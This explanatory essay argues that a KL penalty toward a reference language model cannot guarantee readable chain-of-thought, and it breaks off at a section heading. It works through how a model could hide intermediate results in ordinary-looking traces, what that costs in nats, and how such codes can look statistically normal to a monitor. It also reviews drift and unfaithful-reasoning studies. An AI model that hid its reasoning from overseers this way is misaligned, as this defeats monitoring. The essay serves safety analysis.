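# Why a KL penalty toward a reference language model cannot rule out encoded reasoning

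## What is a KL penalty, and why was it expected to keep reasoning readable?

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that lowers the model's score as it moves away from an earlier version of itself. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers first used the penalty to keep text generators from becoming repetitive or incoherent during trial-and-error training. Language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers and safety researchers want to read it to check how a model reached its answer. Some of them have hoped that the same penalty would keep this reasoning readable.

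### The policy, the trace and the reference model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. The chain of thought it writes before answering is called the *trace*.

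Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores a model's final answer but not the content of its reasoning trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a prominent case. The reward for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning appeared between the right tags. DeepSeek deliberately placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning.

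The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced. For each question, the trainer samples a group of responses and scores them, then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The resulting advantage sets how strongly an update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in that response. If 4 of 16 responses are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, every token in a right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and every token in a wrong one gets about −0.6. The reasoning trace is therefore trained only by its association with the answer, so text that came before right answers becomes more likely whether or not a person could follow it.

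The trainer compares the policy with a second model, the *reference model*, whose weights stay fixed or change only occasionally. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model from which training starts, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run.

### What a divergence costs, token by token

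With a KL penalty, training aims to maximise

E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where r is the reward and the coefficient β sets how much reward a unit of divergence costs. The divergence is the expected value of log(policy(y) / reference(y)) over responses y that the policy itself produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Because the average runs over the policy's own output, the formula is hard on text to which the reference gives very little probability. It is comparatively lenient when the policy merely stops writing some of the things that the reference would have written.

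The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio for the response is the sum of its token log-ratios. By the chain rule, the divergence between the two models over whole responses equals the expected sum, over positions, of the divergence between their next-token distributions, given the text the policy has written so far.

Take a single position. The reference gives some word a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.9, sharing the remaining 0.1 among the other words in the same proportions as the reference does. The cost is

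0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

If the reference had given that word a probability of only 0.001, the same preference would have added 5.9 nats to the KL divergence, sixteen times as much. If a response has a hundred positions that each add the smaller amount, 0.37 nats, and otherwise matches the reference, its total divergence is 37 nats.

The trainer usually estimates the KL divergence from the sampled tokens. Shao and colleagues used the estimate x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. In the example, the estimate is 0.14 when the policy writes its favoured word and 2.39 when it writes any other. The average, weighted by the policy's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is again 0.37.

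The KL penalty is different from the *KL budget*, which is the total divergence per response that a run ends up with or is allowed. Setting β does not fix the budget. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to hit a target, such as 8 nats for a 24-token continuation, or a third of a nat per token. Coefficients are also hard to compare between papers. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* averages the penalty over the tokens of a response and rescales the rewards within each group, so a β of 0.04 there penalizes divergence by a different amount than a β of 0.04 in the formula above.

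### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Among all possible distributions over responses, the one that maximises it is

policy*(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one step of algebra. For any policy, the objective equals β · ln Z − β · KL(policy ‖ policy*). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at policy*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short derivation along these lines and traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered.

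The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If β, the penalty's weight, is 0.1 and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the probability of each right response rises by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to each wrong one. Two responses with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model.

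Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the optimal model would put all its probability on the best response, or on a few tied ones. They argue that this difference explains why penalised training preserves the original model's fluency and variety.

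The formula describes what a perfect optimiser would reach, which real training only approximates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of the safety of models trained to predict text, cautions that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model reaches a given divergence.

### From melodies to GRPO

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to networks that generate melodies and strings encoding drug-like molecules. They rewarded a melody generator for following rules of music theory, and used a frozen copy of the original network as the prior so that training would not overwrite what it had learned from real music. They did not fully trust the reward, because rules of music theory capture only part of what makes a melody good, and the network has to learn the rest from data.

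Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2, using rewards learned from human judgments. This approach is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The KL term was meant to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the learned reward was valid. In the tasks where people judged only style, it was there "to encourage coherence and topicality". The paper did not list readable reasoning as a purpose, and had little reason to, since these models wrote short continuations and summaries with no reasoning trace.

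At the time, RLHF systems commonly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO later simplified, and subtracted the penalty from the reward at each token. Shao and colleagues moved the penalty out of the reward and into the training loss, with a coefficient of 0.04.

DeepSeek kept the KL term for R1-Zero but set its coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. After the first 400 steps, the penalty therefore measured distance from a model that reinforcement learning had already changed. R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This reward slightly reduced performance.

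### Who still uses it

Open training recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to include a KL penalty. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped it in *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO. They argued that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the starting model, but a model learning long chains of thought can diverge significantly anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. They also computed the reward by checking answers against known solutions. This removed one of the reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty, which was to keep the policy within the range where a learned reward model is valid. The DAPO team's breakdown of its gains on a mathematics competition lists five techniques but does not isolate the effect of removing the KL penalty.

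Several later projects also omit the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, explicitly follows DAPO in this, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective as its default. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which concerns mathematical reasoning with tools, also leaves the term out of its GRPO objective. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits it for simplicity and to save memory, because a penalty requires the trainer to run a second model alongside the first.

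Other training recipes keep the KL penalty. *DeepDiver* (2025), which trains models to search the web, keeps it to stabilize training, and *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which teaches a language model to play Go, also includes it in its objective. Nearly all these recipes, with or without the penalty, also clip each update so that the policy cannot move too far from its previous version. Clipping limits the size of each update, but not how far the policy can move from the reference over many updates.

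These are individual research projects, so they are weak evidence of what the largest developers do. In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (June 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute state that most open frontier pipelines, including DeepSeek's and Kimi's, use a KL penalty or an equivalent per-token term. They note that early published work on PPO and on constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles) also included one. But closed laboratories' training details are not public, so it is unknown whether the most capable proprietary models are trained with a KL penalty.

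### What it would mean for reasoning to be unreadable

*Legibility* is how well a specified reader can follow a trace and extract from it the information that the model uses. The reader must be specified because one reader may understand a trace that another cannot. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) likewise define obfuscated reasoning relative to a particular monitor. They also call a trace *load-bearing* if the model needs its content to reach its answer. A trace that the model could replace with filler and still answer as well is not load-bearing, however strange it looks.

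*Encoded reasoning* is reasoning that a model relies on to reach its answer, but whose actual content a reader would miss by taking the words in their ordinary sense. Some papers use the term more narrowly. *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) reserves it for reasoning steps that a model hides through steganography, which means concealing a message in text that seems to contain none. Some other papers apply it only to visibly garbled text. The broader sense is more useful for judging a KL penalty, because the penalty may work better against some forms of encoded reasoning than others.

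Steganographic reasoning is hidden in ordinary-looking text about something else. Roger and Greenblatt built a simple case by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo to begin its answers with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for an election year the model needed for its answer. In semantically shifted reasoning, ordinary words take on a different meaning that the model uses in later steps. The model might write that the harbour is quiet whenever a running total is even, then rely on that sentence later to tell that the total is even. Openly illegible reasoning is easy to spot because the trace itself is unreadable. It might be a run of half-words and stray symbols from which the model still gets the number it needs.

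*Unfaithful reasoning* is a different failure, in which the trace misstates what produced the answer. The trace need not carry any hidden information. If a prompt accidentally contains the solution, for example, a model may copy it and present a perfectly legible derivation that played no part in producing the answer. A model may also do the reasoning in its internal computation, which Skaf and colleagues call internalised reasoning when the choice of tokens in the trace carries none of it. The distinction matters for the evidence because the UK AISI experiments with KL-penalised training concern unfaithful reasoning, meaning a mismatch between what a trace says and what the model then does.

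### Why the penalty looked like an answer

Suppose reasoning traces in plain English and traces in a private shorthand lead to right answers equally often. An outcome reward gives both the same score. The policy could drift towards the shorthand by chance, or because of some small advantage such as fewer mistakes in long calculations, and nothing in the reward would move it back towards English.

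A KL penalty does favor readable reasoning. The reference model learned from a vast amount of human writing, and in most cases from curated instructions and answers too, so it gives plain English far more probability than any shorthand. If it makes a plain trace a million times more likely than a coded one, and both receive the same reward, the best policy under the penalty keeps that ratio. To become as likely as the plain trace, the coded trace must receive an extra reward of β · ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. When β is 0.1, that is 1.38, which is more than the difference between a right answer and a wrong one if these receive 1 and 0. The protection weakens in proportion to β, so when β is 0.001, an extra reward of 0.014 is enough.

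Experience with ordinary text also suggested that a KL penalty would help keep reasoning readable. Ziegler and colleagues expected a policy that optimised sentiment without constraint to produce incoherent continuations, and they relied on the KL term to prevent this. Korbak and colleagues list tasks in which researchers had seen pure reward maximisation damage fluency or variety, including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. The textbook explanation is that the developer wants to stay close to the starting model's style. Golechha and colleagues are wary of the penalty because of their own results, but they still give legibility as one of the reasons for including it.

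It is reasonable to expect a KL penalty to discourage openly illegible reasoning. Garbled text consists largely of tokens to which the reference model assigns very low probability in context. Each of these adds several nats to the penalty, while a mild change of preference adds a fraction of a nat. The weak point is the assumption that probable text will also be readable reasoning. The two go together in human writing because people who write fluent sentences about a harbour usually mean a harbour. The reference model's probabilities reflect that habit, but the penalty only compares them with the policy's probabilities. It doesn't measure how the policy uses the word "harbour" in later steps.

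## Why can text keep its statistics and change its meaning?

This problem was known before chain-of-thought models. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) trained one neural network to describe a picture to another, and added a KL term that pulled the messages towards ordinary English captions. They called this a weak form of grounding, because the messages could have the statistics of English even if "red" meant blue. The same argument applies to reasoning traces and has four steps.

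1. The KL divergence is a function of two probability distributions over strings. Anyone who knows the probability that each model gives to every response can calculate it, and needs no other fact about either model.
2. Whether a trace is legible depends on its text, on a reader, and on the computation that later uses the text.
3. Two models can agree about the strings and differ in how they use them.
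4. So no value of the divergence, taken alone, settles whether the reasoning is legible.

### Where a defender of the penalty could resist

The KL divergence depends, by definition, only on the two distributions. But a distribution over whole responses contains much more than word frequencies. It also fixes the probability of every answer given every trace. The best argument in the penalty's defense is that it covers the answer's tokens too, so it responds to one way the model uses its trace, which is to write the answer that follows.

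A trace in plain English can fairly be called legible, but it may still not help a developer find out how the model got its answer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) defines the usable information in a text, for a given class of readers, as the improvement in their best achievable score on a chosen task when they see the text. A hint in French contains no usable information for readers who know only English, even if it would help a French speaker. By this definition, a trace can contain a great deal of usable information for the model that wrote it and none for a monitor. The paper adds that strange wording is a poor guide to hidden content, since normal text can contain hidden content and strange text can be a harmless by-product of training.

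The meaning of a trace also depends on what the model later computes from it. If a trace ends with "so the total is 40", an English reader has understood it if the model goes on to use 40, but has misunderstood it if the model uses 44.

Two models with identical distributions over complete responses continue every text in the same way, including a trace that an experimenter has edited by hand. So the claim that two models can agree about the strings and still use them differently is too strong as it stands. The models' internal computations may still differ, but if the reference's traces were a good guide to its answers, the policy's traces are an equally good guide for a reader.

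If the KL divergence is above zero, the same text can mean different things to the policy and the reference model. The two models can write identical traces but draw different conclusions from them, while differing by a couple of nats over the complete response. They can differ even more on texts that the policy seldom writes, because the divergence is an average over the policy's own output. A 20-nat disagreement on a text that appears once in a billion responses adds only 0.00000002 nats to that average. An experimenter who tests a model by editing its trace may well be using such rare texts.

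A KL divergence of zero means that the policy's traces are exactly as legible as the reference's, however legible those are. At a given positive divergence, the policy's traces can be more or less legible than the reference's. Suppose the reference writes a correct derivation that ends in 44 but usually miscopies the result, so that it answers 44 only one time in ten. Training the policy to answer 44 every time gives a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats, and makes the trace a better guide to the answer. Now suppose the derivation ends in 40 and the reference still answers 44 one time in ten. Training the policy to answer 44 every time gives the same divergence but makes the trace a worse guide to the answer.

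A defender of the KL penalty can accept all this and still argue that the penalty makes illegible traces too hard to learn, even if a low penalty doesn't prove that a trace is legible. Whether that's true depends on how much changing a trace's meaning increases the penalty.

### Case A: the same trace, read differently

Suppose the task is to work out a restaurant bill. The reference model's traces leave out a 10 percent service charge, so they end at 40 when the right answer is 44. The reward depends only on the answer, and the policy can earn it by still writing 40 in the trace and adding 10 percent when it answers. The policy still uses the trace, because it needs the 40 to get to 44, but a reader who takes 40 to be the total will be wrong.

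The traces haven't changed, so only the answer can add to the divergence. If the reference gives 44 a probability of 0.1 after that trace and the policy gives it 1, the total divergence is 2.3 nats, or 0.0023 nats per token over a 1,000-token response. That is far below the third of a nat per token that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

With β at 0.1, the change raises the share of right answers from a tenth to all of them, which adds 0.9 to the expected reward, while the KL penalty subtracts 0.23. If the traces stay fixed, the best policy under this penalty answers 44 with a probability above 0.999. Raising β to 1 would limit that probability to 0.23, but it would also limit a right answer after a sound derivation to 0.23 if the reference gave that answer the same probability of 0.1.

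The policy need not keep the faulty trace. The best policy keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded responses, so it favors traces that are more likely to lead the reference to 44. How much this helps depends on how often the reference writes such a trace. Suppose it includes the service charge one time in twenty and then always answers 44. Responses with a complete trace and the right answer make up 0.05 of the total, while responses whose trace ends in 40 but whose answer is 44 make up 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. About two-thirds of the best policy's right answers would then follow the wrong total. If the reference included the charge one time in five, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.08, and most right answers would follow a sound derivation.

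So the penalty favours the readable solution when the reference model already finds it fairly often, and on hard problems the reference model may not. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves theorems about how far a model's language can drift when training rewards correct answers. It considers a task that people struggle to solve, where human-like traces mostly argue for wrong answers. If training raises the share of right answers and leaves the traces nearly unchanged, right answers must follow arguments for wrong ones. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the interpretation of those traces has drifted. But the model may instead have stopped relying on the trace and be working out the answer internally, in which case the trace would be unfaithful rather than encoded.

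In Case A, the policy incurs little KL penalty because it writes just what the reference would have written. For the same reason, its traces carry no information about the problem that the reference's traces lacked. The policy can learn to extract more information from them, as with the missing tenth, but it can't store a new intermediate result in them.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) offers evidence that training can change how a model reads an ordinary word. It tested whether models take "some" to mean "some but not all", as people often do in conversation, or literally, as "at least some". The open model OLMo-3 chose the conversational reading 75.6 percent of the time in its base version and 39.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on mathematics from the same base left the figure at 78.2 percent, so the large shift in this model came from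 supervised fine-tuning. Both readings are ordinary English. A monitor that assumed the wrong one would misjudge some inferences, even though the model was not using anything like a private code.

### Case B: a familiar word with a new job

In case B the policy uses a word to convey new information, so the trace changes too. Suppose the policy writes "roughly" before every number it will later subtract, so that "roughly 12" means minus 12. If the reference gives "roughly" a probability of 0.2 and the policy always writes it, each use adds ln(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats, to the KL divergence. Twenty uses add 32 nats, fourteen times the total in case A. The policy also has to leave the word out before numbers it will add. If the reference leaves it out there with a probability of 0.8, each omission adds another 0.22 nats.

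In case A the policy departs from the reference only at the answer, so it is penalized once. In case B it departs from the reference, and is penalized, wherever it has to decide whether to write "roughly", because that decision encodes the content. The total penalty becomes large when a long calculation is encoded this way, and to that extent the penalty works as its defenders hope.

Each use of the word can add less to the KL divergence as the trace goes on. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so after a few uses the reference may assign the word a higher probability. At a probability of 0.5, the word adds 0.69 nats instead of 1.6. A similar effect limits the divergence in case A if the policy writes further steps after switching to 44, because the reference will usually keep using that number once it is in the text.

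Neither penalty depends on how much the meaning has changed. A policy that wrote "roughly" as a plain synonym for "about", at positions where the reference gave it the same probability of 0.2, would also incur 1.6 nats each time. Where the reference was nearly certain to write a word, the policy can give that word a new meaning with almost no penalty, unless the new meaning changes what the policy writes later. A KL budget limits only the amount of hidden information a policy can put into its choice of words.

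Sullivan and Koller show a small error of this general kind in a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained by reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. In its trace, the model mixes up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming the dog. This may be simple confusion rather than a stable new usage. The training also used DAPO, which has no KL penalty.

### Agents that drifted while talking to each other

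Clearer cases come from experiments with pairs of small networks that had to exchange messages in English. The models are long out of date, but the researchers could change the constraint on the messages and measure the effect on their meaning, which is difficult to do with a reasoning trace.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used one network to translate French image captions into English and a second to translate that English into German. After each network had learned translation from other texts, the researchers trained both together. They rewarded the first network with the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, so the first could use English in any way that helped the second.

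They tested two constraints. A language-model constraint added the English message's log-probability under a separate language model to the reward. A grounding constraint added a score for how well the message matched the captioned picture. The table gives results in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. The English column shows how well the messages matched ordinary English with the right content, and the German column shows how well the pair translated into German.

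| Training | French to English | French to German, via English |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| No constraint | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Grounding only | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Language model only | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Language model and grounding | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Without a constraint, the German score improved while the English score collapsed. Adding the language-model constraint recovered about 60 percent of the lost English score with the language model in the table, which was trained on Wikipedia text, and about 85 percent with one trained on image captions. It also improved the German score. So constraining the probability of the text preserved much of the meaning without hurting task performance.

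The language-model constraint didn't preserve all of the messages' meaning. Adding grounding raised the English score by another 1 to 2 points with each of the four language models that Lee and colleagues tried. Messages produced under the language-model constraint alone were slightly more probable as English than those produced under both constraints, but they agreed less with the human translations. On a separate set of texts, they reproduced only 21 percent of the adjectives in the human English, compared with 32 percent under no constraint and 33 percent under both. The language model had pushed the network towards common function words and punctuation.

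Some words changed their meaning. One of the trained models wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 examples where the human English had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, yet the German network could still produce the word for child. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps in the unconstrained runs, less often with the language-model constraint, and never with both constraints.

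Their constraint rewarded text for being probable in general, while a KL penalty compares the policy with its own starting point. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a KL penalty. A speaker network described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener network had to pick it out. The speaker had first learned to write captions, and the KL penalty measured how far it had moved from that original captioning model. After training both networks on the listener's success, the researchers showed the speaker's messages to people.

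On the harder pairs of scenes, the listener trained without a KL term chose correctly 82 percent of the time, while people scored 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. The messages had become repetitions of words such as "camping". With the KL term, the messages looked like sentences again, and the listener scored 79 percent and people 69 percent. The penalty halved the gap between the listener and people from 20 points to 10, but people still scored lower than the 77 or 78 percent they reached with the original caption writer's messages.

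Another version tied the speaker more tightly to its starting point by letting it choose only among 20 captions that the frozen caption writer had produced. Choosing from 20 samples can raise the probability of any caption at most twentyfold, so the KL divergence can't exceed ln 20, or 3.0 nats per message. Even so, one variant of this speaker sometimes used "tree" for the ground, and its listener outscored people, 92 percent to 81.

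In the experiment closest to case A, the speaker chose among up to five captions that people had written for each picture. When the vision components of both networks stayed fixed during training, people did slightly better than the listener. When those components could also learn, the listener chose correctly 96 percent of the time and people 88 percent. In one example, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had settled on a private meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. The caption was in fluent English, but a person reading it would not find the information that the listener used.

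Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, also ruled out odd language in advance. One network gave orders in a strategy game by choosing from 500 common, well-formed instructions, and another carried them out. After the two were trained together on wins and losses, the second network sometimes built spearmen when ordered to build swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger in that game, so the misreading helped the pair win. The pair won 66 percent of its games, but the second network won only 48 percent when it took orders from an instructor that used the words as people had. Misreading explains only part of that drop, because the new instructor had never been trained on winning and was probably a weaker strategist.

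### From two agents to one model

The main difference between those pairs and a reasoning model is how much of the output is constrained. The constraints on the pairs covered only the messages, so the listener in the picture game could change how it interpreted them without penalty. A reasoning model writes both the trace and the answer, and the KL penalty covers both, so the same kind of change incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats in case A. The older experiments therefore overstate how vulnerable a single model is to such changes, although 2.3 nats is a small penalty.

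A large model also uses its words for many purposes at once, and Jacob and colleagues found that this helps words keep their ordinary meanings. They analysed a game in which an instructor sees one of two shapes and sends a receiver either "push red" or "push blue". The two players earn full marks if they both use the messages in their ordinary sense, and also if they both swap them. If the receiver starts out following the ordinary sense 70 percent of the time but the instructor does so only 20 percent of the time, training will lead both to the swapped code. The researchers proved that adding a second instructor, with the opposite task and the same receiver, prevents this. The two instructors' initial effects on how the receiver reads the messages cancel out, so the instructors adapt to the receiver's reading.

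Training on several versions of the strategy game at once reduced misreadings by about a third. The proof covers players with one adjustable number each, but a large language model could give a word a different meaning in bill-splitting problems and keep its usual meaning everywhere else. Varied training therefore probably protects against misreadings less well in a language model than in the simple game.

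Sharing one set of weights may also make drift easier. Two separate networks have to find a new usage by trial and error, while a single update to one model can change both how it writes a word and how it reads it. This is a conjecture that none of the experiments with paired agents tests, but they do show that keeping the reader fixed helps. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained their KL-penalised speaker with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions, people's success with the speaker's messages rose from 69 to 75 percent. Ordinary training of a reasoning model has no such fixed reader, because the same policy writes and reads the trace.

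## How much hidden information does a KL budget pay for?

Researchers who study hidden messages measure concealment with the same quantity that the KL penalty uses. Their standard story has two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who can write to each other only through a warden. The warden stops the letters if anything in them looks suspicious. In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed comparing two distributions: one over the texts that Alice would write if she had nothing to hide, known as cover texts, and one over the texts she writes when they carry a message. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, give his measure as

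KL(cover ‖ text with message)

and call a scheme perfectly secure when this is zero. The two distributions are then identical, so the warden can do no better than guess. Cachin also had a weaker grade. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, describe it as ε-security, which requires the divergence to stay below a small number ε.

If the cover texts are the reference model's traces and the policy's traces carry the message, Cachin's measure is the KL penalty with the two models in the opposite order. If either divergence is zero, so is the other. Schemes with zero divergence exist, but they don't let a policy hide as much reasoning as it likes without a penalty, because a reasoning model works out its hidden message from the prompt, and the trainer compares the two models on that same prompt.

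### How a message can leave the statistics of a text unchanged

Suppose Alice has two phrasings for the same thought and normally picks between them at random, with equal probability. To send Bob one bit, she uses the bit to choose the phrasing. If the bits of her message are distributed like fair coin tosses, each phrasing still appears half the time and in no pattern, so the distribution of her letters stays exactly the same. Bob can read the message if he knows which phrasing stands for which bit.

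The message has to look random for this to work. If 70 percent of the bits were zeros, one phrasing would turn up 70 percent of the time, and each choice would add 0.087 nats to Cachin's divergence. Encryption solves the problem, because an encrypted message looks like random bits to anyone without the key.

In *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, Ryabko and Ryabko (2008) extended the idea from pairs of phrasings to whole texts, using the message to select among equally probable texts. Their construction covers sources with finite memory, where each symbol's probability depends on at most a fixed number of earlier symbols. They report that the number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the source's Shannon entropy as the texts get longer. Entropy measures how unpredictable a source is. A fair choice between two words has one bit of entropy, and a word that is certain to come next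 has none.

Ryabko and Ryabko doubted that this would extend to human language. They showed that for some very complex sources, any scheme that hides messages at a steady rate must be exponentially complex, and they thought natural language was probably such a source. Language models have made the problem easier because they give an explicit probability for every next token. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the newer methods as sampling driven by the message, where the message determines which token the model writes without changing the probability of each token.

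Yan and Murawaki tested a method of this kind by hiding random 128-bit messages in text from GPT-2. It hid 5.93 bits per token, or 99.98 percent of the available entropy, at zero divergence. They also asked three people to sort 250 texts with messages from 250 without, and for GPT-2 they were right 47.8 percent of the time. Reasoning traces can hide fewer bits per token, because GPT-2 was freely continuing snippets of web text, where far more words are possible at each point than in the middle of a calculation.

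The reference model in KL-penalised training also has explicit probabilities, so the obstacle that Ryabko and Ryabko found in natural language does not rule out hiding messages in its text. However, Cachin's definition requires a known distribution of message-free text, and Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody can know this distribution for a model's reasoning. KL-penalised training uses the reference model as a stand-in for it, whether or not the reference model's own traces contain hidden content.

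### Why the same code costs something in training

An early forum post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (A Ray, 2022), left out the effect of the prompt. Ray pointed out that language can express the same content in many ways, and called this freedom its "null space". Ray argued that some accidental features of phrasing would correlate with success, and that the KL penalty would push these correlations into the null space, where they are not penalised.

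A commenter corrected this. If the reference is equally likely to write "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack", a policy that always writes the first has diverged from it, even though a person sees no difference in content. Ray agreed that any change to the distribution changes the KL divergence, and claimed instead that hiding information adds the least divergence where the model is already uncertain about what to write.

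Alice's encrypted message looks random, so her choices of phrasing do too. The correction holds because a reasoning model's hidden message is instead an intermediate result, such as whether a running total is even, which has one correct value for a given prompt. A policy that encodes this result therefore uses the same phrasing every time it gets that prompt, while the reference model uses that phrasing only half the time.

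The minimum KL divergence needed to hide a given amount of information can be derived in a few lines from the definition of KL. The derivation and the figures calculated from it do not come from a paper.

Fix a prompt x, and suppose a code assigns a message to each possible trace. Let q(m | x) be the total probability that the reference, given x, writes a trace carrying message m. If a trace y carries m, then

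reference(y | x) = q(m | x) · reference(y | x, m)

where the last factor is the reference's probability for y among traces that carry m. Now suppose the policy, given x, writes only traces that carry m. Substituting the product into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(policy ‖ reference) = −ln q(m | x) + KL(policy ‖ reference among traces carrying m).

The second term can't be negative, so the KL divergence is at least −ln q(m | x). A policy can reach this minimum if it can represent the distribution that makes the second term zero, in which the traces that carry m appear in the same proportions as under the reference.

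If the reference is equally likely to write a trace carrying 0 and one carrying 1, then q is 0.5 and the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so hiding one bit adds one bit of divergence. Hiding k such bits adds k bits of divergence if the reference's choices for them are independent.

The KL penalty is still −ln q if the policy encrypts the value first. Encryption changes which traces stand for 0 and which for 1, but the reference model still assigns each group some total probability. The same formula applies to a value that the policy works out from its own earlier text, because the penalty at each token compares the two models' next-token probabilities given the prompt and everything the policy has written so far.

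Calculated for a single prompt, Cachin's divergence is infinite for this behaviour. It averages over the reference's text, and the reference writes the other phrasing half the time, while the policy never does. The training penalty stays at 0.693 because it averages over the policy's text.

A less reliable code diverges less from the reference model. If the policy picks the right phrasing 90 percent of the time, the KL divergence falls to 0.37 nats. When 0 and 1 are equally common across prompts, the phrasing then carries 0.37 nats (0.53 bits) of information about the value. The divergence and the information are equal at any reliability if the reference model uses both phrasings equally often and both values are equally common.

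### What a reader without the prompts would see

Suppose the hidden value is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. The reference model picks phrasing A or B at random regardless of the value, while the policy writes A when the value is 0 and B when it is 1.

| Model and prompts | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, any prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
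| Policy, prompts with value 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy, prompts with value 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Policy, averaged over prompts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The penalty is 0.693 nats on every prompt, so its average over prompts is also 0.693. But if we average the phrasing frequencies over prompts before comparing them with the reference's, the divergence is zero. A reader who had only the traces, without the prompts, would find each phrasing in half of them, as in the reference model's traces, so the code is perfectly secure against that reader in Cachin's sense.

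Such an arrangement is called a coupling, which Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024) define in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* as a joint distribution over two variables with a given distribution for each variable on its own. In the table, the hidden value is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the phrasing is A or B with equal probability, under both models. The two are independent in the reference's traces, but one determines the other in the policy's traces. Sokota and colleagues look for couplings with low joint entropy, in which knowing one variable removes as much uncertainty as possible about the other. One application is hiding messages in a language model's output.

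The divergence falls to zero only if the rest of the trace gives no clue to the hidden value. Real traces often restate the question. If a trace restates it completely, a reader has the prompt, and the divergence between the averaged distributions goes back up to 0.693. With partial clues, it lies between zero and 0.693. Even then, the reader could find the pattern only by working out the hidden value for many problems and checking whether the phrasing changed with it, because counting phrasings alone would reveal nothing.

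### Why openly stated results cost so little

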